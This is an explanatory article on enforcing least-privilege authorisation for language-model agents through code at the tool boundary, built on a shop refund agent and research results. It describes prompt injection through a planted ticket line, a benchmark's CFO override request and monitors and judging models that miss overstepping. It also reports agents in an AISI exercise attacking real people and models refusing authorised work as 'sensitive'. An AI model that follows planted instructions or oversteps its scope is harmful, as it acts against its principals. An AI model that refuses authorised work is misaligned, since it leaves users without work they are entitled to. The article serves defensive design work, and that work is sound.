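# Enforcing least-privilege authorisation for language-model agents outside the model

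## Agents, tools and least privilege

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, software trained to continue text, chooses the next step and acts through tools. A tool can be almost any software function, such as a database query, a web request, a file operation or a payment. To use its tools, an agent needs a credential, a key or token that other systems accept, and this credential often permits much more than the task requires. Access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which data, can address this by placing ordinary software between the agent and the systems it acts on. That software checks every requested action against written rules and blocks any action that no rule permits, so the limit holds regardless of the model's input or output. The main ideas behind this approach date from the 1970s, when the concern was several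 people sharing one computer.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop on a user's behalf. The host, which is the program that runs the model, gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host executes any tool call and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. Then the model runs again. For example, when a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, saved to a file, the agent makes tool calls to search the user's email, retrieve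 several messages and write to the disk, although the user didn't name any of these calls.

Many hosts find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tool servers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

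The tool boundary is the point after the model outputs a tool call and before the tool runs. The call is still only a few fields of data, so a check placed there can read the exact action proposed, and the host can still drop the call.

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with four tools: `read_ticket` returns a customer's message, `get_order` returns the record of an order, `issue_refund` pays money back against an order, and `send_email` sends a message. The agent's credential belongs to the shop and can read every order and refund any sum. The task is one ticket from one customer about a $60 order. The shop intends three limits that the credential does not reflect. The agent should read and refund only that customer's orders, email only that customer, and refund no more than the price of the order or $100, whichever is lower. The most it should refund on this ticket is therefore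 $60.

### Why the model's choice cannot carry the limit

The shop can write its limits into the model's instructions, but an instruction only changes the odds of a bad call. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same prompt can yield different outputs, because the system samples each output from a range of likely ones. Training a model never to do something also gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. If a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. A model can also make mistakes without an attacker, such as entering $600 instead of $60.

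Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A ticket might contain, below the complaint, an instruction to refund some other order and email the receipt to a new address. The shop's instructions and the customer's message are in the same context, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

A model that couldn't follow anything it found during a task would be unable to do much of its work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. Tool documentation is also useful only if it can influence what the model does. The researchers distinguish harmful injections from helpful adjustments by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but the origin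 of an instruction is hard to assess in current agents.

Agents can also overstep because doing so helps with the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents were given internet access to download tools but used it against real people and organisations. The open access was one of several causes, along with a hard and sometimes misconfigured task. A milder case could occur at the shop if a customer reported a faulty kettle and the model started reading other customers' orders to see whether the whole batch was bad.

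A check at the tool boundary does not need to distinguish these cases, because a $600 refund on a $60 order is over the limit whether it was caused by an attack, a mistake or misplaced generosity.

### Identity and permission

People often confuse authentication with authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions and is therefore the one to hold accountable.

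Authentication establishes that a request to `issue_refund` comes from the shop's support agent, but it can't distinguish the fraudulent refund from the proper one, because the agent sends both. Surapani and colleagues likewise point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. They also note that, in a single call, the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

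Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, and users or programs acquire them by holding a role. A shop might let the role "support" issue refunds. This is easy to administer but much too coarse for the refund example, because the role is the same for every ticket while the permitted customer changes each time. Attribute-based access control can handle this with a rule that the order must belong to the customer who sent the ticket. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define it for US federal agencies as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. A policy here is the written set of rules for which calls are permitted, for whom and under what conditions.

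### Principles from shared computers

The standard wording of least privilege comes from *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, a section of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The paper opens with the example of an airline reservation agent, who can make bookings and cancel them for people whose names he can supply. Even without suspecting the agent of anything, the airline may sensibly withhold the power to print the full passenger list, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

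Least privilege is hard to apply to a language-model agent because the agent's job is set by requests that arrive while it is running. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", which requires access to that issue, the right to write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. The shop has a milder version of this problem, since "that customer" refers to someone new in every ticket.

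Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access decisions to rest on permission rather than exclusion, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965 and which is now usually called default deny. The reason is that omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice, since a legitimate user who is refused access soon complains. If a list of prohibitions omits something, the system allows the access, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

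Their requirement of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and they distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. At the shop, a check on `issue_refund` would not meet this requirement if the agent also had a general web-request tool that could reach the payment service with the same credential.

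Three years earlier, a panel advising the US Air Force had described a mechanism to do the checking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called it a reference monitor: something that validates each reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements for any implementation:

- it must be tamper-proof;
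- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) states the last requirement more bluntly, adding that testing should be done "exhaustively if necessary".

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system did most of its work with that confinement suspended, including work for users, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, the monitor had some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

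A language model that polices its own tool calls does worse on the same three requirements. The text it reads can change its behaviour, which amounts to tampering, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy correctly. A short policy and a few hundred lines of ordinary code have at least a chance of meeting all three requirements.

### The confused deputy

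Checking every access can still go wrong if the check considers the wrong authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

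The check worked as its rules required. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the shop's broad credential and takes instructions from the text of a ticket, while the payment service checks only the credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content acts with the human user's authority.

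Anderson and Hardy disagreed about the remedy. Anderson wanted each reference checked against the authority of the user on whose behalf the program was running. Hardy thought lists of permitted users could not solve the problem. Tymshare had tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. By then, Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to state when a program could open a file. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify an object and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

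An attribute rule for the shop follows Anderson's approach. The access decision then depends on the ticket's customer as well as on what the credential can reach. Hardy's complaint about growing complexity still applies, because each new tool or exception needs its own conditions.

### One call through the check

Modern systems usually divide access checks between two components. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a policy decision point, which computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point, which enforces those decisions when a request arrives. At the tool boundary, the enforcement point intercepts the call, queries the decision point and allows or blocks the call accordingly. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between the two. A query has a subject,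 an action, a resource and, optionally, context such as the time of day. The answer must contain a decision, which is either true or false.

Suppose the ticket comes from customer 17 and concerns order 882. The model reads the ticket, looks up the order and proposes a refund of $60. In the standard's format, the enforcement point's query could look like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent",
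                "properties": { "ticket_customer": "17" } },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund",
                "properties": { "amount": 60 } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "882",
                "properties": { "customer": "17", "price": 60 } }
}
```

The model supplies only the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The enforcement point takes the ticket's customer from the host's records, and the order's owner and price from the shop's database. This matters because if the model could fill in those fields, so could anyone whose text it reads. The decision point finds that the ticket's customer owns the order and that the $60 refund is no more than the price and under $100, so it returns true. The enforcement point forwards the call, the payment service refunds the money, and the confirmation goes into the model's context.

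Suppose the ticket also contains a planted line about order 913, and the model proposes to refund that order in full, for $240. The enforcement point looks up order 913 and finds that it belongs to customer 52. The query therefore contains two different customer numbers, 17 and 52, and an amount above $100. No rule permits the call, so the decision is false, and under the standard the request must not go forward. The payment service never receives it, although the credential would have been enough to make the payment. The host reports the refusal to the model as the result of the call. If the model tries again with a different amount or order number, the enforcement point checks the new call in the same way.

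The email limit works the same way, but uses the recipient's address instead of the order's owner. A customer who lies about a broken kettle still gets $60 back, because the call is within every limit the shop set. A second $60 refund on the same order would also pass if each call is checked separately. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such accumulated actions among the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

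## Deciding which rules must not depend on the model

A shop that wants its support agent to refund no more than the price of an order can apply that limit in three ways. It can write the limit into the prompt, have a second model review each tool call the agent proposes, or have ordinary code check the amount against the price before the refund tool runs.

| Place | What informs the decision | When it acts | What it can stop |
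|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything in the agent's context, including tickets and tool results | Before the model proposes a call | Nothing directly; it makes some calls less likely |
| Judging model | Whatever its designers pass to it, usually the user's request and the proposed call | After the proposal, before the tool runs | Any call, including kinds nobody foresaw, with errors in both directions |
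| Deterministic code | The caller, the tool, the arguments and records the model can't alter | After the proposal, before the tool runs; also earlier, by leaving tools off the agent's list | Every call that breaks a written rule |

In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock uses the prompt to express intent and enforces rules in the software that carries tool calls and network traffic. Most systems will mix the three, so an organisation has to decide which rules can safely go where.

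### How far a prompt holds

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tests whether a limit stated in the prompt holds under pressure. The test used a registry of 507 tools in MCP format, covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, with each tool tagged by domain, such as payments, identity or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pulled the agent towards a tool outside its domain, 50 for each of four kinds of pressure: a direct request, an implied one, a claim of special authority, and a harmless first step leading to a forbidden second one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model had to pick one tool from between 71 and 182 shown at once.

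Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it had no guidance, and in the second, the prompt listed every authorised tool by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed unauthorised tools from the tool list before the model saw it. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

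| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claims of special authority were the hardest for Haiku, which chose an unauthorised tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to an agent built today. Forcing the models to choose a tool probably also inflated the percentages. In a separate run where models could decline, Haiku made no call on 99% of the requests that its authorised tools couldn't satisfy, with only the prompt to restrain it.

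Uppala describes the 0% scores as true by construction. The score counts how often the model chose a tool outside its domain, and the proxy had already removed every such tool from the list, so a program picking from that list at random would also have scored 0%. If a model names a hidden tool anyway, perhaps because a planted instruction mentioned it, the proxy checks the call again on arrival and refuses it. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how well the models behave, and running more tasks would not make it more certain.

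The guarantee instead depends on correct tags, the right role for each agent, a secure signing key for identity tokens and no route around the proxy. If someone tagged a payments tool as analytics by mistake, the analytics agent could call it and the score would still be 0%, because the score relies on the same tags.

The proxy added little delay compared with a model's response, which typically takes half a second or more. Over 1,000 requests for a tool list on a single machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, mostly to look up the registry. It would take longer over a real network and under heavier traffic.

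Hiding a tool only works when the agent doesn't need it. The support agent needs `issue_refund`, so the tool would stay on its list, and Uppala's proxy would let through a $240 refund on another customer's order. Enforcing limits on amounts and owners also requires checking the tool call's arguments.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested this finer kind of rule, such as one that lets only a ticket's owner cancel it. Their simulated agents worked in airline customer service, in a car and with medical records. When the rules were only in the prompt, the agents broke at least one code-enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the simulated user was trying to cause a violation. Moving from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5 cut the rate on airline tasks from 52% to 20%. Checks in code cut it to zero, again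 by construction.

### Whether a judging model judges permission

A judging model can read a request in plain English and work out roughly what it covers, which code can't do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a widely used judge of this kind. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions, and removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the judge. The judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 sampled calls from ordinary use, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

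In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

Danger and permission should therefore be tested separately, and Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test that does this in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each of its 50 scenarios fixes one operation, down to the amount and the recipient, and places it in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund might fall under an active delegation in one context and a revoked one in another. Because the operation never changes, a reviewer that blocks whatever looks risky gets half the contexts wrong. Three people with security experience labelled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on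 186 before discussing the rest. The researchers tested eight guardrails (models or model-based tools that approve or block actions) on 40 of the scenarios.

| Guardrail | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Permitted operations completed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
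| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

So some guardrails can determine whether an operation is permitted, at least when someone has already gathered the policy and the evidence. Qwen3Guard, the control, sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content. An unauthorised refund isn't harmful content, and Qwen3Guard allowed nearly everything. The results for Nemotron and PolicyGuard are more worrying because both worked from an authorisation policy and still allowed more than half of the forbidden operations.

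A larger test did not reproduce the two perfect scores. Jing and colleagues took 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate access policies. Qwen3.5-27B made 11 mistakes, one of which allowed a user to view a root folder when he owned only a document inside it. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval, but also 171 valid ones. The correct answers came from the two policy engines, which are ordinary software, so a model can at best match an engine on rules the engine can evaluate.

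A guardrail can also block forbidden operations because it is malfunctioning. In one run, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its findings in a structured format. No forbidden operation went through, but the software could not read most of the replies and blocked those operations by default. The model itself denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations, and only 10 of the 80 permitted ones were completed. When the researchers forced a valid format, 71 of the permitted operations were completed. Even then, the model refused a $75 refund by an employee with active authority to refund up to $100, although it had allowed the same refund when asked for a plain decision.

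Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the models that approve or block actions in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. On a benchmark that deliberately leaves the scope of the task vague, these models approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For instance, one user asked for old files to be deleted without saying whose. When the researchers added the missing rules, the models approved only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate ones.

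Codex still sometimes confused danger with permission, even when the rules were stated. In one such run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. It usually gave as a reason that the action was small or reversible. Code that checks ownership does not trade permission off against risk, but somebody has to write the ownership rule first.

### What code cannot decide

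*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when a monitor can enforce a rule exactly, stopping every violation and nothing else. The monitor sees each action a program is about to take and can stop the program before it acts. The rule defines a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and a sequence that has broken the rule stays forbidden however it continues. Exact enforcement is possible if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any finite sequence, whether it is forbidden.

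A monitor can easily enforce the rule "never take an action in the set *H*" by stopping the program exactly when its next action is in *H*. If the rule depends on what a piece of text will do after delivery, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether delivering the text would break the rule. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would cause a harmful action. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes, which has no general solution.

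Both kinds of rule apply to the shop's `send_email` tool. Code can compare the recipient field with an address, but the effect of the body text depends on the person reading it. Amer and colleagues do not prove that misleading text is undecidable, and they point out that their theorems set no minimum on a filter's average error rate. Such theorems do not yet apply to the rule "Do not mislead the customer", because nobody has defined it precisely enough to specify a set of forbidden messages.

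Hong and colleagues sorted 126 requirements for their three agents and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Code could enforce some of these if they were reworded. For example, an airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks could be changed to block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but it would turn away a customer who asked for "something for my trouble".

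Strict rules do block useful work. Silverlock accepts that a broad restriction will deny harmless as well as malicious activity. The measured effects on task success are mixed. On legitimate requests, replacing the prompt allowlist with Uppala's filtered tool list lowered Qwen's success rate from 60.7% to 48.6% and raised Llama's from 77.9% to 82.1%. Hong and colleagues found that task success rose in every comparison, though several of the gains could be due to chance. They suggest that an explained refusal helps the agent try something else. Their benchmark tasks have known right answers, but real customers bring cases that the policy's author didn't foresee. For example, the shop's check will reject a full refund for a $110 kettle that arrives broken.

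An external check also cannot make an agent do the work it permits. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests that differed in one fact, such as the user's permissions. To pass a pair, a model had to act when it had authority and decline when it didn't. The models passed 49% of pairs on average when the prompt included the user's permissions and the source of each document. A perfect external check would raise this only to 63%. In the remaining pairs, the models failed to carry out an authorised request, and the most common stated reason was that the data was sensitive.

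Training and screening also help by reducing the number of bad proposals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of 72 prompt-injection attacks, each tried ten times. On average, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, and none did with the judging model switched on. The attacks had been tuned against an older model. In another study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval prompts. They caught 13.6% of the commands, while the judging model blocked 89%. For a shop choosing between a judging model and a tired employee who approves commands by hand, this is a strong argument for the model, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in selling it.

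Carefully written rules improve judging models further. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, added examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules. One model then detected 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. The tool calls were synthetic and Beno was testing models for his own product, but detection improved in all 23 models compared, and needless interruptions fell in 22 of them. Clear rules help the agent too. When Yang and colleagues reran 384 tasks with the scope stated in the original request, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

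### Sorting the rules

A rule belongs in code if the caller, the tool, the arguments and trusted state are enough to decide it. Trusted state means records that neither the model nor anyone whose text it reads can change. The arguments must be typed fields, such as a number or an order ID. Only another model can interpret a request written as prose, which brings the uncertainty back, as an article from the publisher O'Reilly points out. A model may extract an amount from an email, but code should then compare that amount with the shop's records.

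The shop can sort each rule as follows:

1. Write the rule as a condition on a tool call, precise enough that two people would agree about any recorded call.
2. List the facts needed to decide it, and find each one in the caller's identity, the tool, the arguments or trusted state.
3. If every fact is there, enforce the rule in code. State it in the prompt as well, so that the model proposes fewer calls that the code will refuse.
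4. If a fact is missing, consider whether the shop could start recording it, or whether a slightly different rule would do. If so, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, leave the rule to the prompt and a judging model, and use code to limit the cost of a wrong judgement.

Here is the result for six rules the shop might want.

| Rule | Facts needed | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and refund only this customer's orders | The ticket's customer; the order's owner | Code |
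| Refund no more than the price or $100, whichever is lower | The amount; the order's price | Code |
| Email only this customer | The recipient; the customer's address on file | Code |
| Never refund more than an order's price in total | The amount; the price; earlier refunds | Code, with access to the payment history |
| Refund only faulty goods | Whether the item is faulty | Code, if reworded |
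| Do not mislead the customer | What the message implies; whether it is true | Prompt and judging model |

The email rule depends on the agent being unable to change the address on file. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for updating customer details, a planted instruction could make it change the address and then send the email. The address on file would no longer be trusted state, so the shop would have to move the rule or add one for the new tool.

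The rule on total refunds closes the gap that let a second $60 refund through on the same order. It works only if the shop records each refund before it checks the next one. Otherwise two calls sent at the same moment could both pass.

For faulty goods, the only evidence is usually the customer's description, which the customer can invent. The shop could require the warehouse to log the returned item as faulty before any refund. Code can check the log, but honest customers would wait longer for their money. Or the shop could let the model judge the complaint and rely on the other limits. A liar could then get refunds only on orders placed from that account, with each refund capped at $100 and the total for each order capped at its price. The shop might consider those losses cheaper than inspecting every returned item.

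Models have to judge whether a message is misleading. For judgements like this, O'Reilly recommends limiting the consequences by making actions reversible and having a human review those above a threshold. Hong and colleagues include fixed response templates in their simple checks, so the shop could also have the model write less by confirming each refund with a standard message and filling in the amount from the payment record. The model would still write the rest of the email, and a judging model could review it before it goes out.

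## Choosing where the check sits and who holds the credential

A check written in code will enforce the shop's limits on orders, amounts and email addresses. It could run in any of six places between the model's output and the payment service. These places differ in how much of a call the check can read and how many of the agent's actions pass through it. `issue_refund` is the intended way to pay a customer, but an agent that can also run programs or open network connections may have other ways to do so. So the choice of place depends partly on who holds the payment credential. If only the check holds it, the payment service will refuse any payment request that bypasses the check.

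### Six positions

| Position | What the check can read | What it misses | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | The call's arguments and anything the tool's code can look up | Any tool that nobody wrapped | Open: the unwrapped tool runs as usual |
| Hook in the agent's host program | Every call the host dispatches, and the session it belongs to | What a tool or program does once it is running | Open, if the host skips the hook or doesn't wait for it |
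| Gateway before MCP servers | The full request to the tool server | Tool servers and services that the host reaches another way | Closed for traffic that must use it, open for the rest |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | Local files and programs | Closed, if the machine has no other way out |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and the process responsible | The tool, ticket and customer behind an operation | Open for any operation without a kernel hook |
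| Backend service | The final operation, the credential and the service's own records | The ticket behind the refund, unless the caller sends it | Closed, for every caller at once |

A wrapper is the easiest option to add, because it is only a few lines of code around one tool's function, but developers have to remember it every time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compared wrappers with routes that the operating system enforces. Khan built a gate, a small separate program that has to release each action before a tool performs it. When only wrappers connected the tools to the gate, a forgotten wrapper failed open, and the action took effect without warning. Khan then ran the tools on an isolated network where they could reach only the gate. There the same mistake failed closed, because the unwrapped tool's first outside connection produced an error that a developer would notice immediately.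 Kernel rules that blocked every network address except the gate's had the same effect.

Both of Khan's routes cover only the network. A tool could still write a file that another program acts on, communicate with another program on the same machine, or share memory with it. Khan closed these channels by also limiting what the tool could request from the operating system. An unwrapped test tool got through on all three channels without those limits and on none with them.

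A check inside the agent's own process also has no more privilege than the agent's code, so code running there can skip the check, replace it or change its result (Son, 2026, *Governed MCP*). This matters most for agents that run programs they have written, such as coding agents. The shop's support agent can only propose calls to four tools, so a hook in its host is harder to tamper with.

Host programs can also get the timing of approvals wrong. Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can pause for a human's approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. At the shop, the model might propose a refund and an email confirming it in the same step. If the refund needed a manager's approval, the email would go out while the manager was still deciding. Khan did not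 see the problem on the more natural tasks of an existing benchmark, τ-bench, where models made changes one at a time.

A gateway avoids both weaknesses by running outside the agent's process. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a July 2026 change that requires HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a whole tool by reading that header alone. To enforce the refund limits, it would normally have to read the body as well, because the order number and amount are there.

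A network proxy has less information about each request. According to Silverlock, it can usually identify only the destination and the type of connection, unless the traffic ends at a trusted point that can read it. It therefore can't distinguish a $60 refund from a $600 refund without such a point. The proxy is still useful for blocking connections that should not exist at all.

Every route ends at the backend service, which has the payment history. But an outside payment company won't write the shop's rules into its software, and its records don't show which ticket led to which refund.

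Hiding a tool from the agent's list does not add a seventh position, because the list only shows the model which tools exist. The call is a separate request, and a server that doesn't check requests will execute a call to a hidden tool. MCP lists also now include a caching time, so a client may keep using a list from before the shop withdrew a permission. Since July 2026, the lists also no longer vary by connection. Uppala's proxy both filtered the list and checked the calls.

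### How many actions each position reaches

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, worked out how much of an agent's behaviour each kind of control covers. They listed 15 action paths, which are routes by which a model's decision can take effect. The routes include:

- tool calls to remote or local servers;
- operations that a tool inside the host performs directly, such as writing a file;
- programs that the host starts, including ones that keep running after the call ends;
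- direct network connections, and traffic through a helper program on the same machine;
- work handed to another agent or to a scheduler;
- effects that involve no tool call, such as a host acting on the model's plain text.

They then compared these paths with eight designs. Each design specifies where the check sits and the routing and blocking around it. An action is *checked* if its path crosses an enforcement point. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks the path. If neither applies, it is *bypassed*. Some outcomes depend on how an organisation connects the parts. The table shows how many of the 15 paths have each outcome under each design.

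| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Full tool requests |
| Same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Full tool requests |
| Same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Full tool requests |
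| Host's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool, arguments and session |
| Host's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool, arguments, session and full requests |
| Policy engine inside the host | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
| Kernel control | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, addresses and process history |

A check in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least detail about what the agent is doing. It could stop the agent from contacting the payment service, but it couldn't limit a refund to the price of an order. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. Adding a gateway to the host's permission system gives the check more information but doesn't cover any more paths. Five paths bypass every design except the kernel control: direct operations by a tool inside the host, traffic through a local helper, scheduled jobs, background processes,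 and requests that a tool server sends back to the host.

These counts come from analysis. The researchers drew up the list of paths from real agent hosts, in discussion with two AI models, and they have not proved it is complete. They also ran all eight designs, using 15 scripted actions and no language model. They compared each control's log with a separate record from a sensor in the kernel. Before each run they sent an action that the policy had to refuse, because a control that has started may not be enforcing anything yet. The scripted actions exercised only four of the 15 paths: direct operations by tools, direct network connections, HTTP tool calls and calls to local tool servers. The results for the other 11 paths, including every result that depends on setup, remain untested.

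The host's permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect unchecked. A kernel control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it had no hooks for them. The 13 in the table is therefore the most a kernel control could cover, and ActPlane covered far fewer. Together, the two designs would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

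Being checked only means that an action reached the check. The policy could still give the wrong answer.

Even the builder of a control can overestimate how much it covers. Son put a gateway for tool calls inside the kernel of an experimental operating system and claimed, in the first version of the paper, that it mediated all 123 paths. Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision after a new count found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43. Ten of the remaining 16 only read descriptive information or touched nothing that needed protection, but the other six could store, fetch or exchange data unchecked. The gateway covered all 20 MCP tools, and the six gaps were in lower-level requests to the operating system.

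Without the ten harmless paths, Son's gateway covered 43 of the remaining 49, or 88%. Complete mediation still fails, because one open path to the payment service is enough to issue a refund. So the shop should count the paths to each thing it wants to protect. For the payment service, it can make most of those paths useless by controlling who has the credential.

### Identity and tokens

To check a refund, the gateway has to establish which agent is calling and for which ticket, without relying on anything the model wrote. The software that starts the run should put both facts in a token that the model never receives.

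The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier to get wrong. It removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, and gets it back as an ordinary argument. The model might supply another customer's handle by mistake, or because an attacker planted it in text the model read. MCP's *Security Best Practices* tells servers not to accept a handle as proof of identity, and to store each one under a user ID taken from a verified token. The shop should treat ticket numbers the same way.

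Most such tokens follow OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the software presents it with each request. A scope is a label on the token for a kind of access, such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to tool servers as follows:

1. The client, the part of the host that talks to tool servers, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to get a token, and usually which scopes it needs.
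2. The client requests a token and names the tool server it is for. If the agent acts for a user, the user approves the request in a browser.
3. The client sends the token with every request. The server must reject a token that has expired or that was meant for a different server.
4. If a later call needs another scope, the server refuses the call and names the scope. The client can then request a wider token.

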